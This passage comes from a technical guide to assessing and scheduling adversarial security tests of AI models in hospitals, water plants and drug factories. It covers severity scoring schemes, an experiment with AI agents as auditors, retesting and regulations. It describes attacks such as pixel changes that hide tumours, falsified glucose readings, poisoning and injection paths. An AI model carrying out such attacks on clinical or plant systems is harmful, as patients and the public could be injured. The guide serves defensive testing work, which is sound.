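| False glucose readings double the insulin dose | 60 of 100 attempts | The patient's phone | Probably not before the patient feels ill | Death | Critical |
| Small pixel changes hide a tumour from the model | 98 of 100 scans | The model file, and a scan on its way to the hospital | Often, because a radiologist reads every scan | Late diagnosis | Medium |
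| A ticket records a failed pump check as passed | 1 of 100 tickets | A contractor's account | Sometimes | Pump breakdown | Medium |

The attack with the highest success rate does not get the highest rating. A dose limit in the pump would lower the pump attack's rating, even if the attack still fooled the model 60 times in 100. The radiology attack's rating should rise to High if radiologists hurry through scans with low scores.

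A clinician or process engineer should fill in the harm column, because technical measures can miss harm entirely. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on a network of 100 hospital technologies. When clinical procedures were made more dependent on those technologies, the paper's index of clinical harm rose from 1.021 to 7.567, while its measure of technical exposure stayed the same. This follows from the formulas, because only the harm index includes dependency. The result therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how large it is in real hospitals.

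### What CVSS captures and omits

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, which privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which version 4.0 rates separately for the flawed system and for connected systems. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores from 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

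Attack complexity has only two values, low and high, so an attack that works on 2% of scans can get the same score as one that works on 90%. The base score also leaves out how likely the attack is to be noticed and whether a wrong output goes into a monthly report or to an insulin pump.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, warns against using the base score alone. Users can add Threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and Environmental metrics, which adapt the score to a particular site. NVD supplies neither, so a hospital that copies a score from the database still has to adjust it for its own circumstances. A score of 10.0 may also mean only that the supplier released no details, because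 NVD then assumes the worst case.

CVSS 4.0 added safety values for industrial systems to the Environmental and Supplemental metric groups, as SecurityWeek reported. Supplemental metrics provide context but don't change the score, so plant operators who want the score to reflect danger to people need to use the Environmental metrics.

### Proposals for scoring AI weaknesses

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other established schemes. The scores barely differed between types of attack, so they were of little use for setting priorities. The researchers called for new metrics specific to language models.

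Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, think that much of the problem comes from scoring each attack in isolation. They draw a tree for each outcome, such as a leak of health records. To cause the leak, an attacker must first control what the model reads, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then inject an instruction. Each step gets a CVSS exploitability score, and the tree combines them into a score for the whole path. The tree also shows where one control would block several paths. This is useful, but if a step has no CVE entry, the analyst still has to base its score on assumptions.

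*STRIDE-AI* (2026) is simpler. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, and rates a product of 5 or less Low and 20 or more Critical. Poisoning a model's parameters gets a likelihood of 1 because it takes significant resources and no public tools exist for it, so its product can't exceed 5. A poisoned insulin model that could kill patients would therefore rate Low, while an easy prompt injection that slightly degrades summaries would rate Medium (5 × 2 = 10). An assessor who uses this method should set a minimum rating for any finding that could kill someone.

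OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, has developed a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS base score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, such as the agent's autonomy, its tools and its memory. T depends on whether a working attack exists, and M falls from 1.0 to 0.67 as the safeguards get stronger. In OWASP's water example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent, which shuts off a city's supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, F is 7.5 and T is 0.97. With no safeguards, M is 1.0, so the result is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 9.2, which raises the flaw from Medium to Critical.

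The ten factors all have equal weight, which is hard to justify. Requiring an operator to approve every command might well prevent the shutdown, but it would lower the autonomy factor from 1 to 0 and the score only from 9.2 to 8.9. The assessor could also count the approval step as a safeguard in M, but then it would count twice. Strong safeguards cap every score at 6.7, or Medium, however severe the remaining harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. It also advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by small differences within a severity band.

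*SkillVetBench* (2026) uses a language model to score add-on "skills" for agents. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84, and those with supply-chain flaws had a mean of 2.30, yet the model rated both kinds as suspicious. On the benchmark's own five scales, which run from 0 to 3, every harmful category averaged between 1.00 and 2.19. The scales therefore seem better at separating harmful skills from harmless ones than at ranking the harmful ones.

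CVSS is still useful for ordinary flaws in the software around a model, because patching teams already use it. For a weakness in the model itself, the assessor can use the format of the findings table above to give a severity band and the reasons for it. A reader who disagrees with the rating can then see which entry to dispute.

### The Security Posture Score

The Security Posture Score that Eniolade used rates a whole model instead of a single weakness:

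SPS = 100 × (0.35R + 0.25M + 0.20C + 0.20B)

R is 1 minus the drop in the model's AUROC under a one-step gradient attack (FGSM). M is 1 if a membership inference attack does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. C is 1 minus 12 times the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies), with a minimum of 0. B measures how far a patient's record must move towards that of a patient with the opposite outcome before the prediction changes.

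Eniolade applied the score to three models that predict deaths in intensive care from eight features. The table gives each component, with its contribution to the total in brackets.

| | Plain logistic regression | Calibrated random forest | Hardened boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-attack robustness (35%) | 0.767 (26.8) | 0.324 (11.3) | 1.000 (35.0) |
| Membership-inference resistance (25%) | 0.965 (24.1) | 1.000 (25.0) | 1.000 (25.0) |
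| Calibration (20%) | 0.000 (0.0) | 0.748 (15.0) | 0.446 (8.9) |
| Boundary distance (20%) | 0.232 (4.6) | 0.416 (8.3) | 0.440 (8.8) |
| Total | 55.60 | 59.60 | 77.71 |

The forest beats the plain model by four points even though the attack damages it far more. The forest's AUROC fell by 0.676, which left it at 0.324 at most, well below chance. Under attack, it tended to rank survivors as more likely to die than patients who died. Better calibration made up for almost all of the points it lost.

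Calibration matters to clinicians, but it has little to do with resisting an attacker. Removing it and scaling the other weights to total 100% would give the plain model 69.5 and the forest 55.8, reversing their order. Membership inference has a quarter of the weight but hardly separates the models. Its score also uses average attack accuracy, which can hide a few highly exposed patients.

A score of 80 or more means "production", 65 to 80 means "conditional" and anything lower means "not recommended". The plain model and the forest are both in the lowest band, so the verdict is not misleading here. But a model with zero robustness and perfect marks elsewhere would score 65, which is "conditional". The weights came from consultations with clinical, regulatory and ML specialists, which Eniolade describes in a companion paper. Other specialists might reasonably choose different weights. A hospital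 that uses the score should set a minimum for each component and read the component scores before the total.

#### The hardened model's perfect score

The hardened model's robustness score of 1.000 may mean that training on altered records made the model resistant, or that the attack was too weak to test it. Tree models have no useful gradients, so the test uses those of a logistic regression trained on 30% of the data. Eniolade acknowledges that if this surrogate's gradients never pointed in a harmful direction for the boosted trees, the changes were effectively noise, and that the evaluation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

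The other results are only weak clues. The same kind of surrogate badly damaged the forest, so its directions were of some use on these data. But on the boundary test, which queries the model itself, the hardened model scored 0.440, hardly better than the forest's 0.416. Training that made the model much harder to fool would probably have produced a bigger difference, although the test follows a fixed path and may miss the nearest boundary.

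Eniolade suggests reporting the surrogate's own AUROC, which would at least show whether it had learned the task. A more direct test would attack the boosted trees through queries, without a surrogate. Until someone runs that test, an assessor should record the perfect score as "no damage from this attack" and treat the model's robustness as unknown.

### AI agents as auditors

Eniolade's main experiment tested whether AI agents could carry out this audit by themselves. Each agent received a model, patient data and written instructions, and could use at most 40 commands to write and run the tests and file a report. Three language models each audited six clinical models three times. The 54 runs cost about $47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o succeeded in 11.

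Five of GPT-4o's seven failures ended without a report, and one produced an empty file. In the seventh, the component scores were right but the agent reported a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. A hospital can catch this kind of mistake by having ordinary software recalculate the total.

Even 18 successes out of 18 leave some doubt about an agent's reliability, because one with a true success rate of 85% would get this result about 5% of the time. The marking was lenient because it accepted totals within five points of the reference, which is more than the gap between the forest and the plain model, but the two successful agents stayed within one point. Claude's results were identical across runs only because it chose the same random seed each time, which was also the seed in the reference solution.

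The instructions contained the formula, settings and pseudocode for every attack. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow an audit procedure, but it does not show whether they would choose the right attacks or notice that a surrogate was too weak. Developers have since released stronger models, so the success rates are already out of date. It makes sense for agents to run the routine tests, which took Claude about 25 minutes for all six models, while a specialist decides what to test and investigates any result that looks too good.

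### What a clean result proves

If a test finds no failures in n independent random trials, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound p on the failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.3% after 1,000. It applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a hospital tests 100 scans from one scanner and then buys another, the bound does not cover the new scanner's images.

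It also does not cover an attacker who searches for failures. In the three-feature ward model from the section on clinical tests, a change of up to 0.4 in each feature could remove a patient's flag. If a tester picks changes at random within that limit, only about one in 830 removes the flag, so a hundred trials would find no failures 89% of the time. The tester would then report a failure rate below 3%. An attacker who knows the weights succeeds on the first attempt. The difference between random testing and a deliberate attack is usually much larger for images.

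A skilled tester's failure to find an attack is better evidence that a model can withstand attackers, but no formula converts it into a probability. Its value depends on what access the tester had, which methods they tried and how long they searched. The report might therefore read: "In 40 hours with the model file, two testers found no change of up to four brightness levels that hid any of 200 tumours in version 3.2." Readers can judge from this what remains untested, which they could not do if the report recorded only that the model passed.

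### Fixes and what they cost

#### Changing the model

Robust retraining, also called adversarial training, replaces the usual training objective with a harder one:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ max L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), where no value in δ exceeds ε

For each example, adversarial training first searches for the most harmful permitted change, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on the altered example. With a ten-step search, training takes roughly 11 times as much computing. The model may also get worse at its ordinary task. In Eniolade's intensive-care test, the hardened model's calibration error was about 0.046, compared with 0.021 for the forest, although the two models also differ in design. Retraining mainly protects against the kinds of change included in the training data, so a classifier that resists small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the image.

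A certified bound proves that no change below a certain size can alter the result. For the linear ward model, the calculation is exact: no change below 0.35 in every feature can remove that patient's flag. For a deep network, one common method adds random noise to many copies of a scan and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies would get that answer, the answer cannot change unless the total alteration (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) exceeds

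σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the bound is 0.32. This sounds useful, but spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a small colour image, it allows a change of only about a fifth of one brightness level per value. The noise itself is about 64 levels, enough to bury a small tumour, and the model has to process each scan hundreds or thousands of times. Certified bounds therefore suit models with a few measured inputs better than models that read scans.

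#### Changing what surrounds the model

Input checks reject data that are malformed, unsigned, too old or physically impossible. They take little computing power, but they can also reject genuine data. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine scans in a department that takes 300 a day, staff have to deal with three false alarms a day, each of which delays a patient.

An independent sensor gives the plant a reading that does not pass through the model. CISA and its partners recommend alternative sensor output where AI actively updates control logic, along with safety thresholds and points where a person can step in. A second sensor measuring the tank's level helps only if the attacker cannot reach both sensors. If both report through the same controller, breaking into that controller may be enough to falsify both readings consistently.

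Human review can catch errors whatever their cause, but it takes time and reviewers miss some of them. In one study, radiologists reading forged CT scans missed nearly all the cancers that had been removed from the images. Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that the attacker could not alter, such as a fingertip blood test before an unusually large insulin dose. A second reading of 300 scans a day, at two minutes each, would take ten hours, so most departments would have to reserve it for the riskiest cases.

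The last option is to work without the model for a while. CISA and its partners tell plants to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's performance drops too far. They also warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The fallback therefore requires ongoing training, and a plant cannot count on it without having practised it.

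For most findings, the cheapest good fix is outside the model, such as a limit on the pump's dose or an overflow switch on the tank. Changing the model makes more sense when a wrong output directly causes harm and nothing downstream can catch it, as when software clears scans that nobody will read.

### Retesting with someone who knows the defence

The assessor first repeats the attacks that succeeded, using at least as many attempts as before the fix. Small samples can make a useless fix look effective. If an attack worked six times in 100 before the fix and twice in 100 afterwards, a result at least this favourable would occur about 14% of the time even if the fix had done nothing.

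Repeating old attacks is only half of the retest. A tester who knows how the defence works should also try to defeat it.

| Fix | What an informed tester tries |
|---|---|
| Robust retraining | Longer searches, and kinds of change that were not in the training |
| Certified bound | Changes just outside the bound, and inputs that skip the noise step |
| Input check | Inputs that pass the check and fool the model at the same time |
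| Independent sensor | A single account, cable or controller that reaches both sensors |
| Human review | Realistic altered cases mixed into a normal day's work |
| Fallback without the model | Triggering the fallback on purpose, at a bad moment |

A fallback can create a new weakness. If a plant's detector switches off after ten rejected readings, an attacker can send ten bad readings and then tamper with the process while it is off. The retest should include this kind of misuse. It should also include ordinary inputs, to check that the fix has not made the system worse at its job.

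Someone other than the person who built the defence should do this test, because the builder will probably think of the same attacks they designed it to stop. The tester should have the full design and the new model file. If no attack succeeds, the assessor can lower the rating but should record the same details as for any other clean result.

### Devices that nobody can patch

Some devices will never get a fix. The supplier may have closed, the operating system may be obsolete, or the model may be sealed inside equipment that a hospital isn't allowed to alter. Preuveneers advises Zorz to change everything around such a device.

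The hospital can start by limiting which people and systems can reach the device. In a simulation by Patel and colleagues, a highly connected hospital network had 56.3% more technical exposure than one divided into segments. The researchers chose the number of links and the odds of an attack spreading, so the result is better evidence that segmentation reduces exposure than of how much it does. Monitoring can also help because medical devices, though unlike office computers, behave predictably, so a device that suddenly contacts a new address stands out.

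Isolating a device can also harm patients. Patel and colleagues point out that disconnecting it abruptly may interrupt monitoring or treatment, particularly during a procedure. They cite a 2021 incident in which the loss of a cloud-based cancer information system interrupted radiotherapy at several healthcare organisations, although nobody had attacked the radiotherapy machines directly. Before disconnecting a monitor from the network, a hospital should find out which alarms and records depend on the connection and arrange a substitute, such as a nurse at the bedside.

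For home equipment, the patient's phone is often the weakest part. Preuveneers, who worked on phone-based diabetes support in 2008, told Zorz that the first assumption he would now drop is that the phone is a trusted device, because of the other apps that run on it. If the pump can enforce a maximum dose, the limit therefore belongs there rather than on the phone. He notes that banks make customers wait before changing their transaction limits. A pump could similarly delay any increase in its maximum dose, provided that a clinician can override the delay in an emergency.

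If an old pump has no such setting, the clinic can stop the model from sending doses to it automatically and have the patient confirm each dose against a separate meter. If the patient can't do this reliably, the clinic should replace the pump. Until the replacement arrives, the finding keeps its original rating, along with the name of the person who accepted the risk and the deadline for replacing the pump.

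## Deciding how often to repeat the assessment

A clean test result covers one version of a model, with the inputs and equipment of that time, against the attacks that the testers knew. Suppose testers try and fail to make a scan-reading model miss a tumour in March. The supplier retrains the model in May, and the hospital buys a different make of scanner in July. In September the server's operating system goes out of support, and in October university researchers publish a better attack. The March report is still accurate, but it describes a system that the hospital no longer has, and it doesn't cover the new attack.

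A finding can also become more serious even if the device doesn't change. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a flaw that a penetration tester exploited will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the device's life. A hospital that accepted a finding three years ago because the attack took rare skill should therefore rate it again.

### How long a weakness stays unseen

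Suppose new weaknesses appear at a constant rate and every test finds all of them. A weakness is then equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, so with an interval T it stays unseen for an average of

T / 2

A new weakness goes undetected for an average of six months with yearly tests and about six weeks with quarterly ones. If four weaknesses appear each year, yearly testing leaves an average of two undetected at any time, and quarterly testing leaves an average of 0.5.

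Real tests miss things. If each test has a chance q of finding a given weakness, the average becomes

T × (1/q − 1/2)

If each test has a 50% chance of finding a weakness (q = 0.5), the weakness stays unseen for an average of 18 months under yearly testing and 4.5 months under quarterly testing. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the weakness. A one-step gradient attack that cannot find a weakness in January will not find it in April either.

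Weaknesses also tend to appear when a system changes, rather than at a constant rate. If a water plant retrains its anomaly detector every January and tests it every December, a weakness introduced by the retraining goes undetected for eleven months. The plant could remove nearly all of that delay at no extra cost by moving the test to the week before the new version goes into use. A newly published attack differs because the weakness may have been in the model from the start, and attackers can start using it at every site at once.

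A weakness remains exploitable until it is repaired. If repairs take four months, the average exposure is ten months with yearly tests and five and a half with quarterly ones. Testing four times as often then reduces exposure by 45%, compared with 75% under the simple formula, which leaves out repair time. A site with slow repairs should probably spend money on speeding them up before adding more tests.

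A weakness that appears the day after a yearly test can last until the next test, almost a year later. For an insulin pump with no dose limit, that worst case matters more for planning than the average.

### Fixed dates and triggers

A trigger is an event that starts a new test before the next scheduled date. Triggers concentrate testing where new weaknesses are likely.

| Trigger | Smallest useful response |
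|---|---|
| Retraining | Check the new data, repeat the earlier attacks and search for new ones before release |
| New scanner, sensor or data source | Update the map and test inputs from the new source |
| Vendor update | Rerun the fixed test inputs, and repeat the attacks if the model or its input code changed |
| Newly published attack | Decide whether an attacker in the threat model could use it, then try it on a copy |
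| Security incident | Save the inputs and logs, and test the route that the intruder used |
| Unexplained drift | Find the cause before anyone retrains the model |

Triggers don't prompt a reassessment when nobody notices the event, as when a vendor updates a hosted model without notice, or when a system changes in many small steps, none of which seems worth a test. Under the July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, reviewers of computerised systems in medicine factories should assess the combined effect of several changes, including changes in other systems, and look for undocumented changes, for instance by auditing the configuration. These checks should be scheduled for fixed dates because no single event prompts them.

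In Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from its manufacturing procedures. Staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable by itself. A periodic review then compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site had never received a rating above medium. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were absent, the tool rated deviations low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating.

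Nobody had attacked the tool, but an attacker who wanted deviations to look minor could have exploited the same weakness by leaving out certain words. The scheduled review had in effect revealed a missing trigger for reassessment, and the manufacturer afterwards required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site whose data it had not been trained on.

Insiders know fixed audit dates in advance, so someone who is secretly changing records can stop for the week of the audit. A few of the checks should therefore be unannounced.

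Test data also become less useful when they are reused. If developers see the same 200 scans fail every year, they may tune the model to those scans, perhaps without meaning to. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S would have manufacturers record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times. A tester can keep the old set for comparison and add new scans that the developers have never seen.

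### Natural drift or an attacker

Most drift probably has an innocent cause, such as a flu season, an ageing lamp or a recalibrated sensor. But an attacker can also degrade a model's performance by changing the distribution of the underlying data. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists this among its threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025).

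Whether a hospital would notice one clinic altering its scans depends on whether it measures drift for each clinic or only in total. Suppose 60 outside clinics each send 100 scans a month, and the tumour model normally gives 10% of them a high score. One clinic starts altering its scans, and only one of its 100 scores high. The hospital's total falls from about 600 to about 591, well within ordinary variation (the standard deviation is 23). At the clinic itself, a count of one or zero would occur by chance in only about one month in 3,000. If the hospital checked all 60 clinics every month and flagged any with a count that low, it would get a false alarm about once in four years.

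After an alarm, the investigator first stops any scheduled retraining, because retraining the model on tampered data could silence the alarm. The investigator also saves the inputs, scores, model version and settings before anyone changes or deletes them.

The next step is to rerun the fixed test inputs. If the outputs differ from those on record, the model, its settings or the code that prepares its inputs has changed, and the change records should show what changed. If the outputs match, the incoming data are the more likely cause, and the next place to look is the systems that supply them.

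Suppose the detector's error on one tank level at the water plant has risen slowly for six weeks. An engineer compares the controller's readings with the copies in the historian. If they differ, a software fault or a person changed the values after they left the controller. If they match, the engineer measures the tank by hand to check the sensor. A wrong sensor reading could come from wear or from tampering at the sensor, and installing a replacement in a locked housing helps to show which.

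| Check | Favours a natural cause | Favours tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Matches a season, a repair or new equipment | Matches an unusual login or a new account |
| Spread | All equipment of one type | One clinic, account or channel |
| Direction | Errors in both directions | Errors that always favour one party |
| Copies of the data | Agree along the whole path | Differ between two points |
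| Independent measurement | Confirms that the process or patient has changed | Contradicts the recorded values |

No single row is enough to distinguish an attack from a fault. A worn sensor also affects one channel, errs in one direction and gives readings that differ from a manual measurement. An attacker who is willing to wait might start in the week of a repair so that staff blame the repair.

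An explanation should therefore account for the size of the drift as well as its date. A new scanner that takes 5% of a hospital's scans cannot explain a 30% fall in high scores. If the investigator still has no adequate explanation, the site should treat the drift as a possible attack. It should keep the suspect data out of training, rely on the independent measurement in the meantime, and have a named person decide when to close the case.

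### US rules for devices and hospitals

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to plan how they will monitor and address vulnerabilities after a device goes on sale. They must also release patches on a regular cycle that they can justify, and must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The section sets no interval for testing, so a hospital cannot assume from a device's legal status that anyone has tested its model against adversarial attacks this year.

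The 2023 edition of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommended that manufacturers repeat security tests after release at intervals that match the risk, such as once a year. The February 2026 edition probably keeps that advice, since Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that it replaces references to the old quality system regulation with references to its successor. The 2026 guidance is final, but it contains recommendations, not requirements.

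The FDA holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, and its guidance tells manufacturers to assess how exploitable a flaw is instead. Three years without an incident are therefore a poor reason to skip a test. The FDA also expects manufacturers to explain how risk will pass to the user when support for a device ends. A hospital should schedule a reassessment for that date, since it may be taking over work that the manufacturer used to do.

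The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices covers attacks on models in more depth, including poisoning, evasion and model theft. Hunton expected revisions and delays after the change of president. The draft can help an assessor choose tests, but the assessor should not cite it as a requirement, and even a final version would only make recommendations.

The long-standing security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to evaluate their security periodically and whenever their operations or surroundings change, but it does not set an interval. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring a vulnerability scan at least every six months and a penetration test at least every twelve. A proposal is not binding, so a hospital should check for a final rule before describing these intervals as law. They are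 reasonable for the network around a model either way, but a team could carry out both tests without ever giving the model an altered medical image.

### The EU AI Act and the standard for plants

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must include measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 sets no test interval, but Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

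Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, and so does AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so a water plant's anomaly detector may or may not count. If operators rely on it to prevent overflows as well as to detect intruders, the plant should assume that the rules will apply.

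The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Suppliers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date, because older compliance guides may still give the original dates.

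For plants, the main reference is IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. It becomes binding when a contract, an insurer or a national law requires it. The series covers the owner's security programme, risk assessment, patching and the supplier's own testing, including penetration tests. Owners largely set the intervals themselves, based on their assessment of risk. The series was not written with trained models in mind.

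IEC 62443 grades protection by the threat it should stop, from accidental misuse at security level 1 to a well-resourced specialist at level 4. Level 2 covers intentional attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. If AI tools let someone with general skills do what used to take a specialist, a plant built for level 2 may need more protection even if the plant hasn't changed. Owners should therefore review the chosen level at least as often as they assess the plant.

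### Medicines: one annex in force and two drafts

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the version in force for medicines manufacturers in the EU. The two drafts of July 2025 would make substantial changes but are not yet in force.

| | Annex 11 of 2011 | Draft Annex 11 | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Required, with no interval | Required, at intervals that the manufacturer justifies by risk (14.3) | Regular monitoring of performance and input drift |
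| Changes | Only under a defined procedure | Significant changes need revalidation | Any decision not to retest a model needs full justification |
| Penetration tests | None | Regular, for critical systems facing the internet (15.19) | None |
| Tests with deliberately altered inputs | None | None | None |

The draft clause on penetration tests would not cover a tablet camera on an isolated network, for example, because the camera does not face the internet. The manufacturer could meet both drafts without anyone ever trying to fool the model. An inspector might still object, since PIC/S also expects manufacturers to keep up with new security threats and improve their protection in response.

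The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and the programme in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* includes a question to experts on whether Annex 22 needs its own text on tampering with AI systems or whether Annex 11 already covers it. The draft Annex 11 is strong on passwords, networks and access rights, but offers little protection against someone who sends a misleading input through a channel they have permission to use, so there is a good case for adding a sentence on this to Annex 22.

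#### Where the drafts stand

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft in early November 2026, according to Bhandari. EMA (2026) had counted about 1,300 comments on it by February and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that Annex 11's drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer.

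EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final texts of both annexes for delivery to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission then has to publish them and set the date they take effect. Until that date, the 2011 text still applies. Manufacturers can adopt the draft intervals early at little risk, because a justified interval and a record of changes would also satisfy the 2011 clause on periodic evaluation.

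The draft still excluded generative AI from critical applications, but that exclusion may be changed or dropped. Paris reports that many commenters objected to banning particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the use and its risks. The workshop examined whether guardrails could make such models acceptable, and EMA said it was still considering the consultation results. One of its questions to experts was how manufacturers could keep guardrails validated when the underlying model changes. If the final text does admit language models, how often manufacturers have to test them will probably depend on the answer. For now, a manufacturer would be unwise to build a batch-release process that depends on the exclusion being removed.

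### Three one-year calendars

The intervals below are suggestions for hypothetical sites and would need adjusting to local risks. The person who signs should have the authority to stop using the model, because the decision takes longer if they can only pass on a concern.

A clinic that issues the insulin system might work to this calendar:

| When | Work | Who signs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | The pump enforces its dose limit, and the software rejects old or unsigned readings | Duty clinician, for each alert | Readings, doses, model version and alerts |
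| Quarterly | Rerun the fixed test inputs, compare some patients' sensors with fingertip blood tests, and list the phones and pumps in use | Clinical engineer and diabetes consultant | Results beside those of the previous quarter |
| Yearly | Evasion test on the model, penetration test of the phone, wireless links and cloud account, and review of the dose limit | Medical director | Methods, versions, number of attempts and open findings |
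| On a trigger | Test a new model, meter, phone system or pump, and investigate any unexplained high or low glucose | Diabetes consultant | The decision on automatic dosing, with its reasons |

Illness can change a patient's glucose, so an unusual run of readings may be real, and only an independent measurement such as the quarterly blood test can confirm it. The manufacturer may have to carry out the yearly model test, in which case the clinic should obtain the methods and results as well as the certificate.

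At the water plant, retraining sets the rhythm.

| When | Work | Who signs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Compare controller readings with the historian, and log changes to thresholds and stored data | Shift operator, with a copy to the security lead | Mismatches, and the name behind each change |
| Quarterly, before each retrained version goes into use | Audit the new training data and run a fixed set of attacks on the old and new versions, including a slow drift | Process engineer and security lead | Hashes of the data and model, and both sets of false-negative rates |
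| Yearly | White-box search on copied live readings, penetration test of the route to the historian, and an operator exercise | Plant manager | Report, repair dates and retest results |
| On a trigger | Test after a new sensor, remote connection or vendor update, an intrusion elsewhere in the company, or unexplained drift | Plant manager | The decision to keep, restrict or switch off the detector |

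If the plant retrains in January, April, July and October and shuts down for maintenance in August, the penetration test belongs in August and the white-box search can be run on the new version in October. A budget of 20 test days would allow three days for each retraining and eight for the yearly work, including any retests after repairs. A supervisor who can correct historian records should not sign any of these entries, because the checks are partly meant to examine those corrections.

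For the tablet camera, much of the calendar can follow the draft annexes.

| When | Work | Who signs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Monitor lamp brightness, reject rates and unauthorised changes to the model | Line operator, for each alarm | Alarm log and audit trail |
| Before each batch release | Check for unexplained changes to settings or results | An independent reviewer, with the outcome available to the person who releases the batch | Signed audit-trail review |
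| Quarterly | Run physical samples of good, cracked and deliberately marked tablets | Process expert and quality assurance | Photographs, model version and misses for each type of defect |
| Yearly | Periodic review of all changes and incidents, and a new adversarial test | System owner and quality assurance | Review report, and the reasons for the next interval |
| On a trigger | Assess a new lamp, camera, tablet colour or coating before use | Quality assurance | Retest result, or the justification for not retesting |

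Neither draft includes the deliberately marked tablets or the yearly adversarial test. Physical samples age and chip, so the factory should inspect them before each run and replace any whose condition no longer matches its label.

### Faster attackers and cheaper tests

AI-assisted intrusions rose in the autumn of 2026, and automated tests have become cheap. Both developments favour shorter intervals, though by less than one might expect. Suppose a test costs K, λ weaknesses appear each year, and each one costs the site an expected loss of h for every year it stays unseen. If every test finds everything, the yearly cost of testing and losses together is

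K/T + λ × h × T/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2K / (λ × h))

If a test costs K = £20,000, two new weaknesses appear each year, and each unseen weakness costs h = £20,000 a year, the best interval is one year. If faster attackers quadruple h, the interval only halves, to six months, because of the square root. With h at £20,000, a test that costs £1,250 would shorten the interval to three months.

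For an insulin pump, where the loss is a patient's life, the clinic can base the interval on the longest time it is willing to leave a dangerous weakness undetected. It should not use the formula here.

Cheap tests also find different things from expensive ones. If the instructions for an automated audit like Eniolade's include a weak attack, every run repeats it, so running the audit nightly catches regressions quickly but misses the same weaknesses each time. It is sensible to run the automated tests on every new version, keep the specialist's search at least yearly, and spend some of the savings on methods that nobody has yet tried on the system.

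A fixed testing schedule is less useful against very fast attackers. If intruders can exploit a published software flaw within three days, a quarterly test will usually come weeks too late. The site has to follow security notices and patch promptly, which under the PIC/S draft might mean immediately for critical vulnerabilities. But each emergency patch changes a validated system, and if retesting takes long, the site must either stay exposed while it waits or run software that nobody has checked.

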